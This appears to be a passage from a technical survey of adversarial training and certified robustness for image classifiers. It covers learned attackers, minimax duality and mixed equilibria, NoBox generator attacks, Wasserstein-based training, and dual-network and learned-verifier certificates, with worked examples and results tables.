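The PGD-trained classifier has nearly the same accuracy under all three attacks. Compared with it, the classifier trained with the noise-only attacker is 12 points more accurate under 20 steps of PGD and 19 points less accurate under Carlini-Wagner. Baytaş and Deb call the robustness of the noise-only attacker's classifier comparable with that of the best gradient-based methods, but on CIFAR-10 this is true only under the weaker attacks. On CIFAR-100 it kept a lead under Carlini-Wagner, with 38.25% accuracy against 22.87% for PGD training. But its accuracy there also fell steadily as the attacks got stronger, and a still stronger attack might well reduce the lead.

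The 80.87% in the last row is the highest robust accuracy that Jiang and colleagues report. They obtained it by combining their gradient attacker with adversarial interpolation training, a method by Zhang and Xu. For each training image, interpolation training picks a second image at random and changes the first so that its internal features move towards those of the second. It also softens the label by keeping half of the weight on the true class and spreading the rest evenly over every class except that of the second image.

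These figures probably overstate robustness. Plain interpolation training loses 13.6 points between the weakest and the strongest test in the table, which suggests that the weakest test missed many adversarial examples. The version with the gradient attacker loses 7.4 points and ends at 73.46%. That is higher than the 70.69% that the best model in Robey and colleagues' comparison scored under AutoAttack, but Jiang and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, so 73.46% is an upper bound and probably a loose one.

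Even their main method shows some of this with a slimmer attacker network, which cut the time per epoch from about 620 to 480 seconds. On CIFAR-10, the classifier trained with the gradient version of the slimmer attacker had 53.02% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, better than with the full-sized one, but a test with PGD alone would have ranked the wrong attacker first. Under Carlini-Wagner, the same classifier had 42.72% accuracy, below the 46.8% that Mądry and colleagues' network kept under PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss.

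A variant of GanDef keeps the discriminator after training and uses it to catch attacked images that the classifier gets wrong. This raises accuracy under 20 steps of PGD from 45.62% to 73.56% but lowers clean accuracy from 84.05% to 63.97%. Liu and colleagues report no attack designed to fool the classifier and the discriminator together. Carlini and Wagner's attacks on MagNet, which also has a detector, give reason to expect that such an attack would succeed.

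### Learned attackers and current PGD training

Later work on robust training has mostly started from PGD. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) describes several methods that grew out of it, none of which learns its attacker. Some give more weight to images near the decision boundary, some treat misclassified images differently, and others use a normally trained model to guide the robust one.

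Learned attackers are still used against fixed classifiers. *Attack Assessment and Augmented Identity Recognition for Human Skeleton Data* (2026) describes one called AT-GAN, which starts with a generator that already produces realistic samples. Training then changes the generator's output just enough to fool the target classifier, whose weights stay frozen.

The best evidence for joint training is still a 2020 result on CIFAR-100, where the two-step attacker led PGD training by 7 to 8 points. None of the joint training methods covered here was evaluated with AutoAttack or compared with a PGD baseline that used early stopping and millions of generated images. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether a learned attacker could compete with current PGD training.

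## When the order of attacker and defender does not matter

In the min-max objective, the defender chooses the classifier's weights first, and the attacker then chooses the worst permitted change to each image. In the reverse order, the attacker chooses how to alter the data, and the defender then trains the classifier on the altered data. If both orders give the same objective value, neither side gains from seeing the other's choice.

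### Two games and the gap between them

Suppose an attacker moves every input by at most $\varepsilon$ without changing its label, and let $Q$ be the resulting data distribution. The attacker may act at random, sending copies of the same input to different places. Let $R(\theta, Q)$ be the average loss of classifier $\theta$ on data from $Q$. In most of this section the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so $R$ is the share of errors. Its value under the worst attack is the adversarial risk, which is one minus the true robust accuracy.

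The classifier-first game has the value $\min_\theta \max_Q R(\theta,Q)$, and the attacker-first game has the value $\max_Q \min_\theta R(\theta,Q)$. For any particular classifier $\theta'$ and attack $Q'$,

$$\min_\theta R(\theta,Q') \;\le\; R(\theta',Q') \;\le\; \max_Q R(\theta',Q)$$

The left-hand side does not depend on $\theta'$, nor the right-hand side on $Q'$. Choosing the $Q'$ that makes the left as large as possible and the $\theta'$ that makes the right as small as possible gives

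$$\max_Q \min_\theta R(\theta,Q) \;\le\; \min_\theta \max_Q R(\theta,Q)$$

When both players play optimally, the defender's loss is never higher if it moves second than if it moves first. This is weak duality, and it holds for any loss function and any set of classifiers. The difference between the two losses is the duality gap, which measures the advantage of moving second. Strong duality means that the gap is zero.

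### Two classifiers and a coin toss

A small example from Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, has a gap that randomness closes. Inputs are points on a line. Half of the data has the label −1 and sits at 0. The other half has the label +1 and sits at −1 or 1 with equal chance. The attacker can move each point by at most 1, and the defender has only two classifiers to choose from:

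- $f_1$ answers +1 to the left of −½ and −1 everywhere else.
- $f_2$ answers +1 to the right of ½ and −1 everywhere else.

Without an attack, $f_1$ misclassifies only the point at 1, so its risk is 1/4. Under attack, it misclassifies every point, so its adversarial risk is 1. The attacker moves the point at 0 to −1, where $f_1$ outputs +1, and moves the point at −1 to 0, where $f_1$ outputs −1. The attacker can leave the point at 1 in place because $f_1$ already misclassifies it. By symmetry, the adversarial risk of $f_2$ is also 1.

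Now suppose the defender tosses a fair coin to choose a classifier for each input, and the attacker must choose the change before the toss. The attacker can still cause an error on every point labelled +1 by moving it to 0, where both classifiers output −1. The attacker can move the point at 0 left, which fools only $f_1$, or right, which fools only $f_2$. Either move works half of the time, so the adversarial risk is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 3/4. A biased coin would raise the risk, since the attacker would target the likelier classifier.

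An attacker who commits first can also guarantee an error rate of 3/4. The attacker moves every +1 point to 0 and sends each −1 point left or right with equal probability. Any classifier the defender picks then misclassifies all the +1 points and half of the −1 points. If the attacker could not randomise and always sent the −1 points to the right, the defender would pick $f_1$ and misclassify only half of the data.

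| Order of play | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Attacker commits to one destination for each point | 1/2 |
| Attacker commits and may randomise | 3/4 |
| Classifier commits and may randomise | 3/4 |
| Classifier commits to $f_1$ or $f_2$ | 1 |

The two middle rows describe a mixed Nash equilibrium, in which both players choose at random and neither can do better by changing its own strategy alone.

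The coin toss helps only because the defender is limited to these two classifiers. A classifier that always answers −1 has an adversarial risk of 1/2, which is better than the coin toss. Averaging the two classifiers' scores, $-x-\tfrac12$ and $x-\tfrac12$, instead of choosing between them at random, produces this same classifier. No classifier can do better than 1/2, because the attacker can move all the data to 0, where both labels are equally common. The gap is therefore zero when every classifier is allowed, even if the defender doesn't randomize.

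Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, turn this kind of argument into a general limit for two labels. An attacker can move two points with opposite labels to the same place if they lie within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, and any classifier must then get one of them wrong. If the labels are equally common and a share $s$ of the data can be paired this way, every classifier has an adversarial risk of at least $s/2$. Finding the largest possible $s$ is an optimal transport problem in which pairing two points has cost 0 if they lie within $2\varepsilon$ of each other and cost 1 otherwise. Pydi and Jog prove that the minimum total cost determines the lowest adversarial risk exactly, and they compute the resulting limits for several real datasets. In the example, every point has a partner, so $s$ is 1 and the limit is 1/2.

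### The theorem and its proof

Meunier and colleagues prove that the gap is always zero if both sides may randomise. For a distribution $\mu$ over classifiers, called a mixture,

$$\inf_\mu \max_Q \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\, R(\theta,Q) \;=\; \max_Q \inf_\mu \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\, R(\theta,Q)$$

(The infimum, inf, is the value that the defender can approach as closely as it likes but may never reach.) The result covers neural networks, and the loss does not have to be convex. The main assumptions are mild:

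- The inputs belong to a space in which every closed ball is compact. Lists of pixel values satisfy this under all the norms used here.
- The loss is never negative and has an upper limit. Counting errors satisfies this, but cross-entropy does not unless something caps it.
- The loss is upper semicontinuous in the input, which means that it cannot suddenly drop at the limit of a sequence of inputs. For the error count, this holds if the classifier's score is continuous and inputs exactly on the decision boundary count as errors.

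The attacker's set of choices is convex, because choosing at random between two permitted attacks $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ gives another permitted attack. It is also compact, because no point moves further than $\varepsilon$, so no part of the data can escape to infinity, and because the limit of a sequence of permitted attacks is itself permitted. The defender's mixtures form a convex set too, since combining two mixtures gives another mixture. The average loss is linear in both $\mu$ and $Q$. Under these conditions, a minimax theorem by Ky Fan lets us exchange the minimum and maximum.

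If the defender must choose either $f_1$ or $f_2$ without randomizing, its set of choices is two separate points, which is not convex, and the argument fails. Randomizing between them makes the set convex, but each player needs to randomize only when moving first. Meunier and colleagues show that against a fixed mixture of classifiers, a random attack does no better than moving each input to its single worst position. Likewise, a defender who already knows $Q$ does as well with the best single classifier as with any mixture.

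In general, the theorem gives only approximate equilibria, because a best attack always exists but the defender may have no best mixture of classifiers, only mixtures that come arbitrarily close to the optimal value. An exact equilibrium exists if the defender mixes a finite number of classifiers.

The attacker may know the probabilities, but it must choose its attack before learning which classifier the coin toss selects. If it saw the result first, it would attack that classifier directly, and the risk in the example would return to 1. Repeated attempts also weaken the defence, as they do with diffusion-based cleaners.

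### When a single classifier is enough

The theorem guarantees nothing about a single deterministic network, whose adversarial risk can be anywhere between the value of the game and 1, as with $f_1$. In several cases, however, a deterministic classifier does as well as any mixture.

One case where the order does not matter is when the classes are far apart. Meunier and colleagues note that if inputs with different labels are always more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class has an adversarial risk of zero. Building this classifier would require knowing where every possible image of each class lies, so the result shows that it exists but not how to train it.

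Meunier and colleagues show that the gap is also zero, without any mixing, when the loss is convex in the classifier's parameters and the set of parameters is convex. Linear classifiers with the logistic loss meet these conditions over a bounded region, which gives the loss an upper limit. But Meunier and colleagues point out that this result has limited relevance to classification errors, because earlier work had proved that no convex loss is a good surrogate for the error count when an attacker is present.

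For two labels and a fixed budget, a suitable cut-off also turns any mixture into a deterministic classifier that is at least as robust. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the mixture answers +1 to $x$. For each cut-off $t$ between 0 and 1, define a deterministic classifier that answers +1 wherever $p(x)$ is above $t$ and −1 elsewhere. Suppose the attacker can push $p$ down to 0.3, but no lower, for an input labelled +1. The mixture is then wrong with probability 0.7, and the deterministic classifier is wrong for every cut-off from 0.3 upwards, which is 70% of the cut-offs. The same calculation works for inputs labelled −1. The average adversarial risk of the deterministic classifiers over all cut-offs therefore equals the mixture's, so at least one of them must match or beat it.

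In the example, cut-offs below ½ give a classifier with a risk of 1, and the others give a classifier that always answers −1 and has a risk of ½. The average risk over the cut-offs is ¾, the same as the coin toss's. So with two labels, tossing a coin can help only if the defender cannot use the classifiers that the cut-offs produce. This may well be the case when the defender is limited to networks with a fixed architecture, though a defender who can run all the networks in a mixture can usually combine their outputs too.

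This seems to contradict *Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020), which claims that for any deterministic classifier, some randomised one performs better, under mild conditions on the data. The paper also proves that its game has no Nash equilibrium when both sides are deterministic. According to Meunier and colleagues, however, these results concern a regularised attacker, which is penalised for making changes. A penalty makes randomness more useful. Suppose the attacker gains 1 for each error it causes and loses 0.6 for each point it moves. Moving a point then gains it 0.4 against a classifier that it is certain to fool, but loses it 0.1 on average against a mixture that it fools half of the time.

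In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, Pydi and Jog (2022) conclude that their version of the game, by contrast, has a pure Nash equilibrium, in which neither player mixes strategies. They express the lowest adversarial risk as the Bayes error for a pair of distributions, one for each class, that the attacker can reach within its budget. The Bayes error is the lowest error any classifier can achieve when the classes overlap. If the two-classifier example is extended to allow every classifier, both distributions sit at 0 and the Bayes error is 1/2. Whether the defender needs to randomise therefore depends on the attacker's costs and the available classifiers.

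### Learning a mixture

Meunier and colleagues also give algorithms for finding a good mixture of $L$ given classifiers, where $\lambda_k$ is the probability of using classifier $k$. The simplest of them starts with equal probabilities and repeats three steps:

1. Find the strongest attack on the current mixture.
2. Measure the average loss of each classifier under this attack.
3. Lower the probabilities of the classifiers with high losses relative to the others, and adjust the results so that they are still valid probabilities.

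In the two-classifier example, suppose the mixture uses $f_1$ 70% of the time. The strongest attack moves the −1 point to the left. The loss is then 1 for $f_1$ and ½ for $f_2$, so the algorithm shifts probability towards $f_2$. Once $f_2$ is more likely than $f_1$, the strongest attack moves the point to the right instead. If the steps are small enough, the mixture settles near an even split.

Adversarial risk is convex in the mixing probabilities, so here the losses under the strongest attack give a valid subgradient, unlike in the training of a deep network's weights. If the loss never exceeds $M$ and each attack gives every classifier's loss to within $\delta$ of its value under the true optimum, the best mixture found in $T$ rounds is within

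$$2\delta + \frac{2M\sqrt{L}}{\sqrt{T}}$$

of the optimum. For two classifiers and the error count, getting within one percentage point takes up to 80,000 rounds, even with perfect attacks.

Computing perfect attacks is the larger obstacle. The best change against one linear classifier has a simple formula, but against a mixture of linear classifiers the attacker has to find one change that fools as many of them as possible, which Meunier and colleagues show is NP-hard. So strong duality does not provide an efficient way to find the equilibrium, even in the linear case.

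They try to get around this with a smoother version of the problem. It replaces the strongest attack on each image with a weighted average over randomly sampled changes, in which stronger attacks count for more:

$$\alpha \log\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{\,\ell_j/\alpha}\Big)$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the mixture's loss on the $j$-th of $m$ samples. As $\alpha$ shrinks, the expression approaches the highest loss in the sample. Standard methods solve this version faster, with an optimisation error that falls as $1/T^2$ instead of $1/\sqrt{T}$. But the bound on the sampling error contains the factor $e^{M/\alpha}$. In their image experiments, Meunier and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.001. When $M$ is 1, this makes the factor $e^{1000}$, so the bound is useless. They also replaced the random samples with five short PGD runs, because random changes to an image seldom include a strong attack.

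They first tested the method on artificial two-dimensional data, with one class in the middle and the other on both sides of it, much as in the coin-toss example. As before, the defender had only a few simple classifiers to mix, in this case ten randomly generated linear ones, and none could separate the middle from both sides. The best mixture had a lower adversarial risk than the best single classifier once the ℓ2 budget exceeded 2.

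### Mixtures of networks on CIFAR-10

For images, both the networks and the mixing probabilities have to be trained. Meunier and colleagues attack each batch with PGD, using the average loss of the mixture, and then update one randomly chosen network on the attacked images. Periodically, they update the probabilities instead of a network. With only one network, this is ordinary PGD training.

They trained mixtures of up to four ResNet-18 networks with a budget of 8/255 per pixel, running each twice and keeping the better run. The final tests used 100-step versions of PGD with adaptive step sizes and five restarts, adapted to attack the mixture's average loss. The mixtures had over 1% higher robust accuracy than a single network and no loss of clean accuracy. Training took about four times as long with two networks, eight times with three and twelve times with four.

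This is weak evidence for randomisation. The gain is small compared with the sampling error, and choosing the better of two runs adds uncertainty. Meunier and colleagues say that it is hard to draw precise conclusions from experiments that take so much computation. The mixture was also compared only with a single network, not with a deterministic classifier that averages the outputs of the same networks. In the coin-toss example that average beats the mixture, and on CIFAR-10 averaging could account for some or all of the gain. Mądry and colleagues had gained about two points by making one network wider.

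In these experiments, mixing networks also did not prevent robust overfitting, although it appeared to under a weaker attack. Under 20 steps of PGD, a mixture of five networks reached its best accuracy at epoch 198, whereas smaller mixtures peaked around epoch 101. Under the 100-step attack, the five-network mixture's accuracy fell from 47.6% at epoch 101 to 45.3% at epoch 198.

### Adversarial Example Games

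The attacker-first game describes a practical situation, in which an attacker has to prepare altered images for a classifier that it cannot inspect or query. Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, call this the NoBox setting. The attacker knows only the class $\mathcal{F}$ that the target belongs to, such as networks with a certain architecture, and has data similar to the target's training data. Since the target could be any member of $\mathcal{F}$, the attacker prepares for the hardest one to fool:

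$$\max_g \min_{f\in\mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(g(x,y,z)),\,y)\big]$$

The generator $g$ takes the image, its label and random noise $z$, and outputs an altered image within the budget. The noise lets it commit to a random attack, as the attacker does in the coin-toss example. During training, a representative classifier $f$ from $\mathcal{F}$ learns to classify the generator's images correctly while the generator learns to fool it. This resembles the joint training of Jiang and colleagues, except that Bose and colleagues keep the generator instead of the classifier.

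Bose and colleagues' equilibrium result also relies on Fan's theorem. The two orders of play have the same value if the loss is convex in the classifier's output, the generator can represent any permitted attack, and $\mathcal{F}$ is convex, which means it contains the average of any two of its members. The defender then does not need to randomize, because with a convex loss, averaging two classifiers' outputs is at least as good as choosing between them at random. The set of all classifiers is convex, as is the set of linear classifiers on fixed features. The set of networks of a fixed size is not, since computing the average of two networks generally requires a larger network. Bose and colleagues argue that neural networks come close to satisfying convexity, but they do not prove an equilibrium for them.

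For linear classifiers with two labels, they work out the equilibrium. The classifier's weights $w^*$ minimise the robust logistic loss derived earlier for this case. If none of these weights is zero, the attacker's best strategy is to shift every image by $\varepsilon$ per pixel against its own label:

$$g^*(x,y) = x - y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w^*)$$

This moves the averages of the two classes towards each other, and it involves no randomness.

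The condition on zero weights shows how moving first differs from moving second. The noisy pixels are brighter by 0.1 on average for the label +1 and darker by 0.1 for −1, and the attacker's budget is 0.2. An attacker who replies to a classifier that uses these pixels shifts them by the full 0.2. If the attacker commits to this shift in advance, the pixels end up darker by 0.1 on average for the label +1, and the classifier only has to reverse the sign of its weights on them. The attacker does better to shift each pixel by 0.1, which removes the difference in average brightness between the labels. The classifier's best weights on these pixels are then zero, as they are when it moves first.

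Bose and colleagues compared their generator with iterative gradient attacks designed to transfer between models. When the target had the same architecture as the representative classifier but different training data, the generator fooled it 87.0% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 84.0% for the best of the other attacks. On MNIST the two tied at 89.5%. The generator's advantage was larger when the target had a different architecture. In the first four rows of the table, the attacks had access to a VGG-16 network, and in the last two, the targets had robust training.

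| Target on CIFAR-10 | Errors on clean images | Errors under the best other attack | Errors under the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 13.1% | 64.5% | 96.1% |
| Wide ResNet | 6.8% | 58.8% | 85.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 11.2% | 64.1% | 94.1% |
| Inception-V3 | 9.9% | 60.9% | 89.5% |
| ResNet-18, trained on attacks against other networks | 16.8% | 33.1% | 52.2% |
| Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network | 12.9% | 17.2% | 21.6% |

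These attacks transfer much better than those of Baluja and Fischer's networks, but the comparison is loose because they used MNIST and their attacks had to cause a particular wrong answer. Training against a classifier that keeps adapting probably helps, because a weakness specific to one set of weights soon disappears.

The theory doesn't fully explain the results, however. Bose and colleagues found that the strongest attacks also required the representative classifier to perform well on clean images. Most real targets have had ordinary training, so an attacker who prepares for the most robust member of $\mathcal{F}$ is unlikely to face a classifier like it.

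The last row also shows that the generator, the network or both are far from their equilibrium strategies. At an equilibrium, an attacker who could see the classifier would do no better than one who had committed in advance. But against this network, 20 steps of white-box PGD with almost the same budget cause errors on 54.2% of images, compared with 21.6% for the generator.

Alternating updates may not find the equilibrium even when the duality gap is zero. In Cevher's game with the loss $\theta\delta$, both orders of play have the value 0, so there is no gap, but simultaneous gradient steps spiral away from the equilibrium. Bose and colleagues used an optimiser designed for such games, but they call convergence for neural networks an open question.

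## Penalties and certificates from Lagrangian duality

Most of the attackers so far work under a hard limit $\rho$ on the size of the change. A Lagrangian replaces this limit with a penalty, so the attacker maximises the loss minus $\gamma$ times the size of the change, where $\gamma \ge 0$. A larger $\gamma$ leads to smaller changes.

The attack network of Nguyen and colleagues has a loss of this form, in which $\alpha$ is the penalty per unit of Euclidean distance. Because $\alpha$ is the same for every image, the network does best by making large changes to images where they do a lot of damage and small changes to the rest. The equivalent constraint therefore limits the average change over all images, not the change to each image.

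### The worst distribution within a budget

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least average cost of moving the points of one so that they form the other. Let $c(z, z_0)$ be the cost of moving a point from $z_0$ to $z$. An attacker with budget $\rho$ can then turn the data distribution $Q$ into any distribution $P$ with $W_c(P,Q) \le \rho$. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, train classifiers against this attacker. Their method rests on a duality theorem:

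$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,Q)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_P\big[L(\theta,z)\big] \;=\; \inf_{\gamma\ge 0}\Big\{\gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\varphi_\gamma(\theta,z_0)\big]\Big\}, \qquad \varphi_\gamma(\theta,z_0)=\sup_z\big\{L(\theta,z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big\}$$

The left-hand side is a search over distributions. On the right-hand side, the attacker solves a separate penalised problem at each data point, and these problems share only the multiplier $\gamma$.

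It is easy to prove that every $\gamma \ge 0$ gives an upper bound on the worst expected loss. By the definition of $\varphi_\gamma$, moving a point from $z_0$ to $z$ gives a loss of at most $\varphi_\gamma(\theta,z_0) + \gamma\, c(z,z_0)$. The average of this quantity over all the attacker's moves is at most $\mathbb{E}_Q[\varphi_\gamma] + \gamma\rho$, which is the upper bound. The harder part of the theorem is proving that the bound equals the worst expected loss at the best $\gamma$.

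Suppose the loss is $2x$, the cost is the squared distance and $\rho$ is 0.25. With penalty weight $\gamma$, the attacker maximises $2x - \gamma(x-x_0)^2$ by moving every point up by $1/\gamma$, which gives $\varphi_\gamma = 2x_0 + 1/\gamma$. The upper bound on the rise in the mean loss is then $\gamma/4 + 1/\gamma$.

| Price γ | Shift of each point | Average cost | Rise in mean loss | Upper bound on the permitted rise |
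|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

The best penalty weight is 2, where the attacker uses the full budget of 0.25 and raises the mean loss by exactly 1. At a weight of 1 the attacker exceeds the budget, and at 4 it leaves most of the budget unused.

An average budget also lets the attacker move a few points far and leave the rest alone. Suppose all the data sit at 0, and the loss is 1 for points at a distance of 1 or more from 0, and 0 for the rest. If each point had its own squared-distance limit of 0.25, none could move further than 0.5, and the loss would stay at 0. With an average budget of 0.25, the attacker can move a quarter of the data by 1 and raise the mean loss to 0.25. The dual also gives 0.25, with a multiplier of 1. A Wasserstein bound also holds for an attacker with a limit on each point, but it can overestimate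 the loss that attacker can cause.

### Training at a fixed price

Sinha and colleagues fix $\gamma$ and minimise the average of $\varphi_\gamma$, without trying to meet a chosen budget. The algorithm is PGD training with a penalty in place of the projection. The attack starts at the original image and takes gradient steps (15 in their experiments) to increase the loss minus the penalty. The penalty for changing the label is infinite, so the attacker never changes it.

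The inner problem is easy when the penalty weight $\gamma$ is large enough. Suppose the slope of the loss changes by at most $L_{zz}$ when the input moves by one unit, and the penalty is $\gamma$ times half the squared distance, so its slope changes by exactly $\gamma$. When $\gamma$ exceeds $L_{zz}$, the penalty's downward curvature outweighs any upward curvature in the loss, so the objective has a single peak, which gradient ascent finds quickly. The best attack is therefore unique, which rules out the ties that complicate Danskin's theorem, and the gradient at that attack is the true gradient of $\varphi_\gamma$. Sinha and colleagues prove that training then approaches a stationary point as fast as ordinary training does.

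ReLU networks do not meet this condition. A ReLU unit returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at an input of 0. Sinha and colleagues show that finding the worst change to a ReLU network's input is NP-hard, and use a smooth alternative, the exponential linear unit.

Their guarantee covers data from outside the training set. With high probability, for every $\theta$, $\rho$ and $\gamma$ at once, the worst expected loss is at most

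$$\gamma\rho + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \varphi_\gamma(\theta,z_i) + \epsilon_n$$

where $\epsilon_n$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with the number $n$ of training examples but grows with the complexity of the network. Sinha and colleagues concede that $\epsilon_n$ may be too large for security-critical uses. The bound holds without it for the average over a given test set. It limits the average loss, though, and doesn't certify the answer on any particular image.

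The bound also requires the true value of $\varphi_\gamma$. If gradient ascent stops short of the peak, the computed bound is too low and may be false. On MNIST, with a penalty $\gamma$ of about 0.37, the inner problem had a single peak for 98% of the training images. All the training methods compared had at least 99% clean accuracy, and Sinha and colleagues' method resisted PGD best in both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. When $\gamma$ was halved, the single-peak condition failed for over 10% of the images and the methods were harder to tell apart. Against large ℓ∞ changes, their method did worse than PGD training in that norm. They therefore claim guarantees only for small changes and call their method a heuristic for larger ones.

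### Bounds from above and below

Certifying a single image takes an upper bound on its own inner problem. Any permitted change $\delta'$ gives a lower bound on the worst loss, and any feasible dual variables $\lambda$ (prices on the constraints of the problem) give an upper bound $D(\lambda)$:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta', y) \;\le\; \max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y) \;\le\; D(\lambda)$$

A failed attack doesn't prove that the image has no adversarial example, because the middle term could still be large. A small enough $D(\lambda)$ rules out every attack within the perturbation set, including those not yet invented. If every attempted attack fails but the upper bound is large, the image may or may not have an adversarial example.

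Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right with a certificate. As *LiST* (2026) notes, the true robust accuracy lies between this figure and the accuracy under an attack. Papers on certified training, such as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), therefore report both certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack.

To get dual variables for a network, one treats the values in each layer as free variables and puts a price on any mismatch between layers. Take a tiny network that copies its input $x$ into two hidden values, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and gives the wrong label a lead of $z_1 - z_2 - 0.5$ over the true one. The attacker can move $x$ anywhere between −1 and 1. Because the two copies are always equal, the lead is always −0.5 and the classifier is robust. Suppose a verifier knows only that each copy lies between −1 and 1.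 It charges $\lambda$ for the difference between them and maximises

$$z_1 - z_2 - 0.5 - \lambda(z_1 - z_2)$$

The penalty is zero for any values that the network can produce, so the maximum is at least the true worst-case lead for every $\lambda$. This maximum equals $2|1-\lambda| - 0.5$.

| Price λ | Upper bound on the wrong label's lead | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.5 | No |
| 0 | 1.5 | No |
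| 0.9 | −0.3 | Yes |
| 1 | −0.5 (exact) | Yes |

A poorly chosen multiplier gives a bound that is valid but too loose to be useful. The multiplier may be negative here because it enforces an equality, unlike $\gamma$, which enforces an upper limit and so must be nonnegative.

### The dual network

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, choose the dual variables by a formula. They compute a lower bound $\ell$ and an upper bound $u$ for the input of every ReLU. If both have the same sign, the unit is always on or always off, so its output is a linear function of its input. If they differ in sign, Wong and Kolter allow any output in the triangle between the ReLU's graph and the straight line joining its endpoints at $\ell$ and $u$. With $\ell=-1$ and $u=1$, for example, an input of 0 may produce any output from 0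 to 0.5, although the true output is 0.

These looser rules turn the search for the true label's smallest lead into a linear program. It has as many variables as the network has activations, so solving one for every image and wrong label would be too slow. Wong and Kolter show that the dual of this program has the structure of a network almost identical to the one that computes gradients by backpropagation. In backpropagation, a gradient passes through a ReLU unchanged if the unit is on and becomes 0 if it is off. In the dual network, an undecided unit multiplies the value passing back by $u/(u-\ell)$, which is ½ in the example. One backward pass then gives a guaranteed lower bound on the lead.

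The bound subtracts $\varepsilon$ times the ℓ1 norm of the signal that arrives at the input, as in the exact formula for linear classifiers. For the classifier with weights $(2,-1)$, it gives a margin of $1.5 - 3\varepsilon$, which is exact. The undecided ReLUs make the bound loose.

Because the bound is differentiable, training can minimise it directly. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1 per pixel, the resulting network had an error rate of 1.80% on clean images and 4.11% under PGD. The dual bound proved that no attack within this budget could raise the error rate above 5.82%, so the worst-case rate lies between 4.11% and 5.82%. For a network with ordinary training, the error rate was 81.68% under PGD and the bound was an uninformative 100%.

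The certificate can also be used at test time, when the true label is unknown. If it proves that no permitted change alters the predicted label, the input cannot be an attacked version of an image that the classifier gets right. Flagging every input without such a proof therefore catches all of these attacks, but it also flags some harmless inputs.

Computing $\ell$ and $u$ is the slowest step, because it takes one pass through the network for every input pixel and one for every undecided unit. Training on MNIST took five hours and between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. Wong and Kolter considered the method infeasible for ImageNet.

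### Learning the dual variables

The best dual variables for one image resemble those for another, so a network can learn to produce them, much as a learned attacker produces changes. Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018), in *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, train a verifier network alongside the classifier. The verifier $V_\psi$ receives the classifier's activations and the true label, and outputs a price for every constraint between layers. With these prices fixed, the maximisation splits into small problems, one per layer, which have exact solutions. Both networks minimise the same objective:

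$$\min_{\theta,\psi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[(1-\kappa)\,L(\theta,x,y) + \kappa\log\big(1+\zeta(\theta,V_\psi)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\zeta$ is the upper bound on a wrong label's lead, and $\kappa$ weights the bound relative to the ordinary loss. The verifier lowers $\zeta$ by finding better Lagrange multipliers, while the classifier lowers it by becoming more robust or easier to verify.

A learned attacker raises a lower bound on the worst loss while the classifier tries to reduce it, so training can cycle, as in the game with the loss $\theta\delta$. A verifier and the classifier both try to reduce an upper bound on the worst loss, so this kind of cycling cannot arise, although they may still settle at a poor local minimum. A weak attacker makes the classifier look more robust than it is, while a weak verifier understates its robustness but still gives only valid certificates.

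Dvijotham and colleagues argue that a network could not output dual variables that have to satisfy constraints, such as Wong and Kolter's. This seems too strong, because the free variables in Wong and Kolter's dual only have to lie between 0 and 1. A squashing function in the network's last layer would keep them in that range, much as the tanh layer bounds the output of Jiang and colleagues' attacker.

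The next table converts the error rates reported by Dvijotham and colleagues into accuracies. All the networks are small and have similar architectures.

| Dataset and budget | Training | Clean | Under PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Wong and Kolter | 98.20% | 95.89% | 94.18% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Learned verifier | 98.80% | 97.13% | 95.56% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | PGD | 99.40% | 95.34% | 0% |
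| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | Learned verifier | 48.64% | 32.72% | 26.67% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | PGD | 61.00% | 31.92% | 0% |

The zeros mean that the verification method proved nothing about the PGD-trained networks, whose true robust accuracy could be anywhere between 0 and their accuracy under PGD. On MNIST, training with the verifier matched Wong and Kolter's result in six minutes, on a slightly faster processor than theirs.

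Most of the certified accuracy in these results came from training the classifier against an upper bound, rather than from learning the Lagrange multipliers. Dvijotham and colleagues also trained classifiers with a "constant verifier", which sets every multiplier to zero and so gives a crude bound. The best learned verifier raised certified accuracy over this baseline from 95.00% to 95.56% on MNIST, from 27.79% to 29.21% on CIFAR-10, and from 54.08% to 58.48% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

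### Training on interval bounds

Setting every Lagrange multiplier to zero gives interval bound propagation, which computes a lower and an upper bound for each unit, layer by layer. A unit's upper bound uses the upper bounds of inputs with positive weights and the lower bounds of inputs with negative weights. The method ignores any dependence between units, which is why the bound for the two copies of $x$ was 1.5 and not −0.5.

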